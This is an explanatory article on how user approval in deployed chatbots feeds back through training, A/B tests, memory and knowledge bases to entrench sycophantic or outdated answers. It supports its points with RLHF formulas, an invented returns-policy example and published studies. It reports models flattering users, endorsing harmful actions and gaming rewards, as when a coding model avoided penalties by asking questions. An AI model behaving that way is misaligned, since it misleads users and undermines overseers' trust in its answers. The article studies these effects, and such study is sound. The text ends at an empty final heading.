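# Feedback loops in deployed chatbots: how user approval reinforces biased or outdated answers

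## How user approval gets back into a chatbot

A feedback loop in a deployed chatbot is a cycle in which the chatbot's answers shape how users react, and those reactions shape its later answers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the assistants on many companies' help pages, run on large language models, which are programs that compose text piece by piece using patterns from a large body of earlier writing. The companies behind these chatbots count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, check whether people keep using the product, and sometimes train the next version of the model on what they collect. Approval means any user reaction that such a system counts as success, such as a high rating, a thank-you or, in some systems, leaving without complaining.

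The feedback loop often improves a chatbot's answers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used reports of false answers sent through the feedback buttons, along with other labelled data, to train GPT-4 to make things up less often than GPT-3.5 had, according to Cooper and Zafiroglu's *Constraining Participation* (2024). Those users could tell that something was wrong, but someone who asks about a drug interaction or a clause in a lease often can't, and has to judge the answer by how it reads.

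The loop entrenches mistakes only if three conditions hold. Approval must depend partly on something other than correctness, such as tone, familiarity or agreement with what the user already thought. It must be recorded, or at least remain in the chatbot's context when it writes its next reply. It must then affect later answers. If approval depended only on correctness, the loop would reward accuracy, and if either of the other conditions failed, a user's bad judgement would affect only that user.

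The loop can preserve both skewed and outdated answers. A skewed answer departs from the evidence or the rules in a consistent direction, as when a chatbot tells nearly every would-be founder that their business plan is strong. An outdated answer was once correct, but a newer fact or policy has replaced it, as when a chatbot still promises 30 days for returns although the shop now allows only 14. Approval of a skewed answer was misplaced from the start, but a user may have been right to approve an outdated answer at the time. This makes the record of that approval harder to distrust, because a thumbs-up stored in March doesn't show that the rule changed in June.

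### Which reactions count

Explicit feedback is a rating that a user gives on purpose. Implicit feedback is what the company infers from what the user says or does next. Explicit ratings are easier to interpret, but very few users give them. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) searched 40,000 conversations with a large Chinese assistant for signs of dissatisfaction and found 65 clicks on the dislike button. In the same conversations, users repeated a question 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times.

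Companies want implicit feedback because it is so abundant, but using it takes a good deal of guesswork. Hong and colleagues point out that a user who shares an answer may be pleased with it or may want to complain about it. Praise is ambiguous too. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that complaints and corrections were frequent in later turns and praise was rare. In a larger sample, the prompts that had led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and many of the users were thanking the model for complying with a request it should have refused. A system that counted such thanks as success would reward the model for complying with those requests.

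*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) describes an older experiment with a cruder kind of signal, in which researchers trained chatbots to favour messages that kept people talking. Human judges rated the chatbot better overall with several of the signals tried. But the signals based on conversation length also tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages. Controversial messages were most common with the simplest signal, whether the user replied at all, which may be because provoking people is a good way to get a reply.

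Rating buttons avoid some of this ambiguity. In May 2023 ChatGPT offered a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down for each answer, and clicking either one opened a text box and a few checkboxes. Users who regenerated an answer were also asked whether the new one was better, worse or the same. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users that month and found that 76% had used the thumbs, 63% had rated a regenerated answer and 29% had written a comment. These shares are a poor guide to users in general, because the survey recruited people through AI forums, the researchers' own social media accounts and a paid panel whose screening questions asked about feedback. More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 63% were men. Daily users were more likely than others to click the thumbs.

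Users could not change a rating once they had submitted it, even if they later learned the answer was false. This interface restriction matters more for the loop than any of the percentages, because ratings record first impressions, formed before users have acted on the advice.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis that draws on rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, also describes the users who give ratings as a self-selected group who may favour notably good or notably bad exchanges. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) reports a similar pattern for assistants that guide people through recipes and DIY jobs, with ratings clustered at one and five stars. Outside annotators who graded transcripts from the user's point of view gave lower marks than the users had, apparently because they applied stricter standards.

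Whether user feedback reaches training depends first on the provider's rules, and for the large consumer chatbots, rating an answer works almost like giving separate consent. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. If someone who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation around it. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) has a similar exception. With the "Keep Activity" setting off, Google does not use new chats to improve its models, but a user who submits feedback also sends Google the last 24 hours of chats. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company trains on consumer chats if the user allows it. It also stores rated conversations for up to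 five years and may train on them.

Business customers get different defaults. OpenAI does not train on their data unless they opt in. Anthropic also does not train on data from its commercial products by default, according to its help article on those products, but rating a response with a thumbs up or down makes the conversation available for training. Administrators of team accounts can turn off the rating buttons.

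Companies don't necessarily use these permissions, but OpenAI has confirmed that thumbs ratings help shape its models. It said so in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on an April 2025 update that it withdrew for flattering users.

### How training changes a model

In ordinary chatbot products, the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which text it produces, stay fixed during a conversation. Praising or correcting the chatbot therefore does not change the model on the spot, although many people assume it does. The weights change when the company trains and releases a new version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, in about a year.

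The company first pre-trains the model by adjusting its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. The pre-trained model can continue almost any passage but is not yet a good assistant. The company then fine-tunes it on examples of good responses written by people or earlier models.

Approval usually enters at the last stage, reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. People cannot score every response that training generates, so companies often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score a person would give. They also commonly penalise the chatbot for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, called the reference model. OpenAI combines several reward signals,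 covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. How much the user-approval signal can distort the others depends on how heavily it counts in the combined reward.

### Four routes back

Training on ratings is the most direct route. For example, if users put hearts on cheerful goodbyes, the next version of the chatbot says goodbye more often. Something very close to this happened at Meta, where Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a reward model from the "Love" reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot leave on about one message in a thousand. They call this feedback implicit, but it is explicit, because users have to press and hold a message to leave a heart. They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight predicted hearts had relative to helpfulness and safety, and randomly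 assigned real users to each version.

The version that weighted hearts most heavily drew 28% more of them than the version that gave them no weight, or about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. Its tone became bubblier. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, it asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so this signal offered little protection against cheerful but false answers. The live test measured hearts, so it shows that approval changed the chatbot's manner, but any loss of accuracy would be an inference.

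A change made by this route reaches everyone who uses the new version. It is usually slow, because the company has to gather reactions, train, test and release, but it can be fast. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, turns user reactions into rewards for its coding model Composer and ships a new version as often as every five hours. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward never penalised it for code it had not written. Meta's chatbot had drifted the other way, towards fewer questions. The direction seems to depend a good deal on what the company decides to measure.

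Approval can also shape a chatbot outside training, when a company uses it to choose between finished models. For example, a company might release the more flattering of two models because users gave it more thumbs-up. Companies usually compare models with an A/B test, which shows different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. OpenAI's tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The chosen version then goes to all users, though the test may have lasted only a week.

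The fullest public account of this second route is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which covers Meta's social chatbots, the invented characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It reports on 15 successive versions, eight of them released after the public launch in July 2024. Seven-day tests measured how regularly and how much people used each of these eight. Seven raised engagement, by up to 8.8% for regularity and 19.4% for amount of use. Conversations with each released version were used to train the next, so the cycle repeated many times. However, it optimised engagement rather than approval, and the main reward came from trained annotators.

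Meta's engineers had also noticed that raw approval was a poor training signal. Users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where pleasantries are common, so a reward model trained on those clicks favoured flattery. Users also tended to give the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a useful clarifying question that came before it. Nie and colleagues therefore kept predicted thumbs-up ratings out of reinforcement learning and used them only as one score among others when selecting example answers for fine-tuning. User approval still influences later answers this way, but less strongly.

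The third route is the conversation itself, and people mistake its effect for learning on the spot. A language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, so a user's "exactly, that's what I thought" becomes part of the input for the next answer. The effect can be immediate, but it ends with the conversation unless the product has agent memory, meaning stored records of past conversations and results that the chatbot reads before answering. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two sources for ChatGPT's memory: details that users have asked it to remember and information from their past chats. Someone who keeps thanking the chatbot for gentle feedback on draft chapters may get even gentler feedback on the next one. Normally this affects one user, but a company could give a customer-service agent a single memory for all its customers, in which case one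 customer's approval would affect the answers given to others.

A side experiment by Nie and colleagues shows how strongly earlier text can influence later replies. They hid all emojis from the reward model, so the chatbot could not be rewarded for using them, and trained as usual. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attributed the rise to the conversation histories in the training prompts, whose style the model copied and then exaggerated. This happened during training and concerns style, so it does not establish that a chatbot will repeat a factual error because a user liked it. A chatbot's memory can also become outdated, and OpenAI acknowledges that saved memories tend to become incorrect or irrelevant over time. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also drawn on past chats without being told to remember anything.

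Customer service adds a fourth route through the knowledge base, which holds the articles, FAQs and policies that a company's chatbot uses to answer questions. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that refunds take five days, the customer says thanks, and the software files the exchange as a solved case. The next customer with the same question gets the stored reply, or an article that someone wrote from it. An automatic system could reuse the answer within minutes, while an editor might take weeks, but either way the entry can reach every customer who asks about refunds. Retraining the model would not remove a wrong answer, because the answer is stored in the knowledge base and not in the model's weights. Someone at the company has to edit or delete the entry, and they have little reason to check it when customers are satisfied.

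## Theory: when a small bias in approval grows

Suppose slightly more users approve a wrong answer than the right one. How the company repeats its training largely determines whether that difference grows.

### The formula behind preference training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually shortened to RLHF, is a compromise between earning a high reward and staying close to the reference model. If training finds the best possible compromise, each answer to a given prompt ends up with this probability:

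new probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presents this result, which was already standard. The reference probability is how likely the reference model was to give the answer. The reward is the answer's score. β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The smaller β is, the further the reward can pull the new model from the reference model. "exp" means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. Z is the same for every answer to the prompt and only makes the probabilities add up to 100%.

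Z is the same for all answers, so it cancels when we compare two of them. Training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(difference in reward / β). An answer with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability after training, however much users would have liked it.

As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the penalty keeps the chatbot's answers similar to those the reward model learned from, because the reward model is accurate only on such answers. The penalty also stops the chatbot from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. Real training only approximates the formula.

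### An invented example

Suppose the chatbot for the shop with the new returns policy gives the outdated answer (30 days) half the time and the current one (14 days) the other half. Users approve the outdated answer 80% of the time and the current one 70%, perhaps because they prefer a longer returns period. If the approval rate is the reward and β is 0.1, the difference in reward divided by β is 0.1/0.1 = 1. One round of training therefore multiplies the odds of the outdated answer by e¹ ≈ 2.72, which raises its share from 50% to 73%.

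If the company then uses each new model as the reference for the next round, the odds multiply by 2.72 each time, and the probability of the outdated answer rises to 88% and then 95%. Users' opinions haven't changed, but the same ten-point difference has been applied three times. Three such rounds have the same effect as one round with β a third as large, so the penalty is weaker overall even though it is the same in each round.

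If the company instead returns to the original reference model each time, and approval stays at 80% and 70%, the chatbot keeps giving the outdated answer 73% of the time, however often training is repeated. Both conditions are necessary. If hearing "30 days" more often made it more familiar to users and widened the gap in approval to 15 points, the next round would raise the outdated answer's share to 82%, even with the original reference model.

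Now suppose a share q of users look up the policy, approve the current answer and reject the outdated one. The outdated answer's approval falls to 0.8(1 − q), and the current answer's rises to 0.7(1 − q) + q. The outdated answer still scores higher while q is below 1/11, or about 9%. With 20% of users checking, the current answer leads by 12 points, and one round cuts the outdated answer from 50% to 23%. The 9% threshold is low only because the original bias was small. If the other users approved the two answers 90% and 50% of the time, the threshold would be about 29%.

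Assuming an even start also favors the current answer. A model that learned mostly from text written before the change might give the outdated answer 95% of the time. If 20% of users check and the reference model is fixed, the outdated answer's share would fall to 85% and stay there. If the reference model is updated each round, the share would fall to 34% after three rounds. Fixing the reference model therefore limits both the damage from bad approval and the good that careful users can do.

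Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, compared the two ways of repeating training on a real language model. They gave a small model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and then trained it over several rounds to prefer its latest answers to those of the original model. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. When each round built on the last, the trait often kept growing, in some runs to an extreme. When each round restarted from the original model, the trait grew in only one configuration, and it stopped growing there after the second round.

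This fits the formula well, although the preferred answers came from the model itself and no users were involved. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Roe and colleagues name it as a natural candidate for this kind of growth, but they did not include it in the DPO runs.

### When training increases agreement

The returns example assumed that users prefer the wrong answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preferences like this make a model more sycophantic. For prompts in which the user states or implies something false, they measure how often the model endorses it. Their theory assumes unlimited comparison data, a reward model that can fit any pattern in the data, and training that exactly reaches the optimum in the formula. The reward stays fixed, so the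 theory covers one pass through the feedback loop.

Take all the answers the starting model might give to such a prompt, and divide them into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Give each answer the weight exp(reward / β). (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the β used here.) Training increases agreement exactly when the agreeing answers have the higher average weight:

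change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (average weight of agreeing answers − average weight of correcting answers) / Z

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user, and Z is the average weight of all its answers. If a customer writes "I have 30 days, don't I?", the outdated answer is the one that agrees, and the formula gives the same 23-point rise as before.

Because of the factor p × (1 − p), training hardly affects questions on which the model is already confident. If the model gave the outdated answer only 1% of the time, the same ten-point bias would raise this to 2.7% in one round, but three rounds with a moving reference model would raise it to 17%.

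When training is light, agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. When training is strong, the exponential magnifies the highest rewards, so a few very well-liked answers can outweigh the averages. Those answers could reverse the direction whether they are corrections or flattery.

Raters can prefer agreeing answers in most comparisons even when those answers have a lower average reward than corrections. Reward models generally learn from comparisons, and a near-certain loss affects an answer's score much more than a narrow win. Suppose, as an invented example, that nine in ten agreeing answers each beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average reward is lower. The difference in average reward depends on the average log-odds of winning, log(p / (1 −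 p)), over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, where p here is the chance that the agreeing answer wins.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake. They don't test this, but the conjecture matters for deployed chatbots, where the person clicking thumbs-up is nearly always the person who asked.

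Their experiments cover two parts of the argument. They took factual questions with a user's doubt or wrong guess added, had language models write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with three public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, a large minority. The figure is somewhat uncertain because the two sets of answers came from different instructions, so the scores may partly reflect a warmer or more confident style.

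They then tested whether the direction of this bias predicts behaviour. For each prompt they drew several answers from a separate model and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. The separate model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before. These results support the link from a biased reward to biased answers, but do not show the next link, in which users react to those answers and the company trains on the reactions.

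Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. The penalty is just large enough to keep such agreement at the starting model's level. They prove that this correction changes the result of ordinary training less than any other way of preventing an increase. In the returns example, the penalty would be 0.1, which exactly cancels the outdated answer's lead. The chatbot would still give that answer half the time, because the correction only prevents an increase.

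The paper includes no experiment that trains a model with this correction and measures the outcome. It cites earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling, but it is still unknown whether the minimal version preserves the other benefits of preference training. The correction also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and someone who knows that the user's claim is false. For an outdated policy, the second requirement is most of the problem, because a company that knew which answers were out of date could correct them directly.

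### When users accept the default

Most people use the answer a chatbot gives them, or fix it if it is bad enough, without comparing it to others. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models this choice mathematically. Each user wants a slightly different output, such as an article with a particular political slant, and these preferences follow a bell curve. The AI has information about this distribution but not about any one user's preference. A user can describe what she wants, with more detail taking more effort, and the AI returns a weighted average of what she conveyed and its default output. She can also do the whole task herself, which takes a fixed amount of effort.

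Users with common preferences accept the default, because describing a small difference isn't worth the effort. Those with less common preferences make the effort to correct it, and those with the most unusual ones may give up on the AI and do the work themselves. If everyone uses the AI and the parameter for communication effort is twice the variance of preferences, the roughly 68% of users within one standard deviation of the average take the default. Even people who put in effort usually get something closer to the average than they wanted.

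Castro and colleagues then train the next AI on the resulting outputs. Because those outputs reflect a narrower range of preferences, unusual requests take more effort with the new AI, and more users settle for the default. In their simulations where everyone has to use the AI, variety drops sharply in the first round, recovers slightly as users try harder, and then keeps shrinking, a pattern they call a death spiral. When users make the extra effort to be precise, the AI can wrongly treat their requests as evidence that they belong to the nearest common group.

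A bias in the AI's default output spreads in a similar way, because everyone who accepts the default reproduces it. Castro and colleagues prove that the average bias in what people produce is no larger than the AI's own bias, and that it disappears when correcting the AI, or working without it, takes almost no effort. When both take a great deal of effort, people's output is as biased as the AI.

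The AI in this model learns from whatever users leave unchanged, so acceptance counts as approval even though users give no ratings. However, the model is about taste, and it assumes that every output is usable and that users know what they want. A customer who has never seen the returns policy has no basis for correcting what a chatbot says about it. It seems reasonable to treat this as a case where correction takes a great deal of effort. The model then suggests that errors would pass through almost unchanged, but Castro and colleagues do not make this extension.

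### What makes a loop die out

In Castro and colleagues' model, users can stop the narrowing by leaving. When doing the task by hand is a realistic option, variety either stays above some minimum or rises and falls in cycles. In each cycle, the AI gets worse for unusual users, who return to working by hand. Their work then enters the training data, and the AI improves enough that they start using it again. In a simplified version where the AI initially expects only three kinds of output, variety never collapses if communicating with the AI takes little enough effort. But it always collapses if users fail to notice or respond to changes in the AI's default and keep giving the amount of detail that suited an earlier version.

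Loops of this kind were familiar from recommender systems, which suggest films, products or news. Castro and colleagues cite a 2018 simulation by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, in which training a recommender on users' reactions to its earlier recommendations made their behaviour more alike. *LLM Biases* (2026) argues that the long-run variety of recommendations depends on how much of the data reflects users' own preferences and how much comes from AI agents acting for them.

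Data from outside the loop can have the same stabilising effect. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) considers a company that repeatedly trains a model on the outputs its users pick. This pushes the model towards what users prefer, even without an explicit reward. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), Wei, Xie and colleagues also let users' tastes drift towards what they see, similar to the lock-in hypothesis about chatbots and beliefs. They prove that if the company trains only on users' picks, an output with a large enough head start takes over completely.

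Wei and colleagues illustrate this with an image generator and simulated users. When the users began with a preference for aeroplanes, the share of aeroplane pictures rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When they began with a preference for cats, cat pictures came to dominate instead. The ten categories kept nearly equal shares when 90% of each training batch came from a fixed, balanced set of real images. When only half did, the four categories the researchers were trying to protect still made up 6–8% each.

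The proof guarantees a single stable outcome only if more than five sixths of the training data comes from the fixed source, even when users barely care which output they pick. With users as choosy as those in the experiment, almost all of the data would have to come from the fixed source. The proof therefore doesn't cover the encouraging results at 50% and 90%, which were observed in one image task. The fixed data also has to be correct, because a reference set full of the 30-day policy would keep the chatbot stable at the wrong answer.

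In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) simulated 5,000 users choosing among four chatbots by political fit. Each chatbot learned from its own users, while a penalty pulled all four towards a common baseline. Small initial differences between the chatbots grew only when users cared enough about fit, and chatbots responded strongly enough to feedback, to overcome that pull. Below that threshold, the differences shrank. When the simulation reassigned feedback among the chatbots at random, most of the growth disappeared, even though users still chose by political fit.

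Pooling feedback had a similar effect in a training run on a small language model. Two copies trained on synthetic feedback from opposite political audiences gave different answers to 31.9% of test questions, compared with 3.8% when both learned from the whole population. Pooling works here because the two audiences disagree, so it would not correct for a preference that nearly everyone shares, such as wanting 30 days to return a coat.

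A company might also hope to break the loop by retraining its reward model on fresh feedback. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) gives this some support. In its simulations, the chatbot's tendency to earn reward without improving shrank from round to round, though the gains levelled off after three rounds. Restarting from the base model each time was the most robust choice, but it limited flexibility.

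Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* how the same procedure can fail. A chatbot that exploits its reward model's blind spots also produces the data for the next reward model, and retraining on that data can reinforce the errors. They found this especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people really value. Both papers, however, used simulations in which a known standard determined the true quality of each answer. Thumbs-up clicks from customers who have never read the returns policy provide no such standard, and more clicks would only measure the same preference for the 30-day answer more precisely.

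## Experiments with people: which answers they approve and adopt

The users' preference for the wrong answer in the returns example was an assumption. Experiments can test whether, and how much, people reward answers for qualities other than accuracy. In most of them, paid participants compare or rate answers. This resembles clicking thumbs up or down in a live product, though participants seldom have a personal stake in the answer.

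### Convincing answers that are wrong

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether people prefer chatbot answers that match the user's beliefs. They used pairs of answers that Anthropic had collected and already used for training, each with a record of which answer a person preferred. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and fit with the user's beliefs, and estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred. Other things being equal, people were more likely to prefer truthful answers and answers that matched the user's beliefs. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors of people's choices, though not always the strongest.

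No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but training can amplify a bias of that size. Suppose agreement raises the chance from 50% to 56%, and a reward model learns exactly this. Reward models trained on comparisons score answers on a log-odds scale, so the agreeing answer leads by log(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. With β at 0.1, as in the returns example, training to the optimum would multiply the odds that the chatbot gives that answer by about 11, raising its share from 50% to 92%. This calculation is only an illustration, because other features affect the same answers.

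Agreeing answers might also have won because of some other quality that tends to accompany agreement. To address this, Sharma and colleagues ran a second experiment that controlled what the answers said. They prepared three replies to each of 266 misconceptions: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The persuasive reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by a reward model. Claude 2's reward model scored it above the bare correction 95% of the time. This may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers, since the bare correction explained nothing. The agreeing reply usually scored below the explained correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time.

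Human judges followed a similar pattern. Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each persuasive reply with the explained correction. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to somebody else's mistake, and the researchers expected people to be less reliable when judging replies to their own.

The same reward model had mixed effects on chatbots' behaviour. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an older Claude model, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat the mistake about the poem and to give warmer feedback on an argument because the user liked it. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this stage, so its earlier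 training must have contributed too.

Answers selected with the same reward model were less sycophantic when the researchers added an explicit request for the truth to the conversation it scored. The reward model therefore contained some information about truthfulness that the ordinary set-up did not use. The chatbots in these tests are several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. The human preferences are less likely to have changed.

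### Advice that takes the user's side

Many people ask chatbots questions that have no factual answer, such as whether they owe a friend an apology. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues began by measuring how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On 3,027 general advice questions, the models endorsed the user's action more often than human advisers did. They sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

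The paper's main figure is that the models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This is probably a gap in percentage points, because the Reddit posts were selected so that the human endorsement rate was zero, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The rates also count only answers that clearly took a side. A typical model gave such an answer to 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, so the figures show only which side a chatbot takes when it takes one.

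In a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the use of highly rated online comments as the human baseline, arguing that they may not reflect real social life, where people also flatter each other (quoted in Simanaitis, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026). In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single baseline is perfect but noted that the results also held when crowdworkers' judgments were the baseline. They left open whether friends would differ from chatbots more or less than strangers do.

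How people respond to being affirmed matters more for the feedback loop than the choice of baseline. Cheng and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had blamed the person but GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other whether participants thought a human or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not.

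| Estimated effect of affirmation, in points on a seven-point scale | Imagined dilemma, tone varied | Imagined dilemma, stated author varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

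When people discussed their own conflicts, the effects were smaller but all in the same direction. In the live chats, affirmation raised the average intention to return by 13% and trust in the chatbot's ability and integrity by roughly 6–9%. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

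In the imagined dilemmas, the Reddit verdict was the standard for good advice. The live chats had no such standard, and some participants who came away more convinced they were right may well have been. The higher ratings are easier to interpret because they show that people approved more of a reply that took their side, whatever the merits of their case.

The experiments compared affirmation only with criticism, so they can't show whether participants liked support or disliked criticism. Training on the ratings would favour affirmation in either case. The researchers had also tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval.

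Neither a machine-like tone nor an AI label significantly reduced the sycophantic chatbot's effect on participants' judgments. People gave lower ratings to advice they thought came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. The effect was stronger among those who saw the adviser as objective, and participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A company that asked users whether an answer was honest, instead of whether they liked it, might therefore get feedback with much the same bias.

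Cheng and colleagues describe the feedback loop as a risk and think optimising for user satisfaction has probably already made chatbots more appeasing. Their experiments give a reason to expect this, but the researchers did not retrain any model on the participants' ratings. They also asked participants whether they would come back, but did not observe who actually did.

### Taking over a machine's bias

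A chatbot's answers may also change what users believe, and so which answers they approve next. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied how a bias passes from people to a machine and then to other people, using experiments with a total of 1,401 participants.

The main experiment began with 50 people who saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 judgments, and it answered "sad" for 65% of new groups. Another 50 people then did the same task, but after each answer they saw the classifier's answer and could change their own.

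When the classifier disagreed, participants switched to its answer about a third of the time. Their initial answers, given before they saw the classifier's, also became more biased. The share of initial answers that were "sad" rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. It averaged 56.3% over all blocks, up from 49.9% when the same people had worked alone. The standardised effect size was 0.84, which psychologists usually call large.

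Bias did not grow this way between people. Participants who learned from other people's judgments answered "sad" 55% of the time, a rate not significantly different from the first group's. People who then saw those human answers showed no drift and changed their answers in only 11% of disagreements.

The researchers also swapped the labels. Participants who thought the classifier was a person drifted to 55%, as did those who saw human answers labelled as AI. Both the machine's stronger bias and people's view of machines seem to have contributed.

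Noise in the human judgments explains why the classifier exaggerated their bias. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a three-point bias added, its own bias stayed at three points. When they used random labels with the same bias, it answered "sad" every time. If the faces don't help predict the labels, a program matches the most labels by always giving the more common one. Thumbs-up clicks are noisy too, so a system that uses them to pick a single answer could turn a slight majority into a fixed reply. This is an inference from the face task, which involved no ratings.

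A second experiment showed that an algorithm can make people more accurate as well as more biased. Participants watched moving dots and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Working with one that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Compared with how participants had done alone, the two algorithms influenced them equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Users who don't notice this influence have little reason to discount it when they rate an answer.

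The third experiment used pictures from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When the researchers asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing such pictures. They chose white men 32% of the time before and 38% after. The share did not rise in a control group that saw abstract patterns.

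The face experiment had three steps but did not complete a feedback loop, because the last group's answers never went back into the classifier. It shows that people can adopt a machine's bias, but not that the bias would keep growing over repeated rounds. Glickman and Sharot also left open how long the effect lasts.

Later experiments with different tasks support the basic finding. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* used AI recommendations that either reinforced or contradicted stereotypes about men and women. People's judgments moved towards the recommendations in both cases, so the AI could weaken a stereotype as well as strengthen it. The result held in a repeat with twice as many participants per group.

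Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had participants diagnose an invented disease from the colours of cells in tissue samples. In their earlier work with this task, people kept making a biased AI's mistakes after it stopped helping them, even though the task was easy and the mistakes were noticeable. In the new experiments, warnings about AI errors reduced this carry-over. Telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time worked better than telling them it was right 80% of the time. Even after a warning, people who had the AI's help made more errors than people who worked alone.

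### What corrections add

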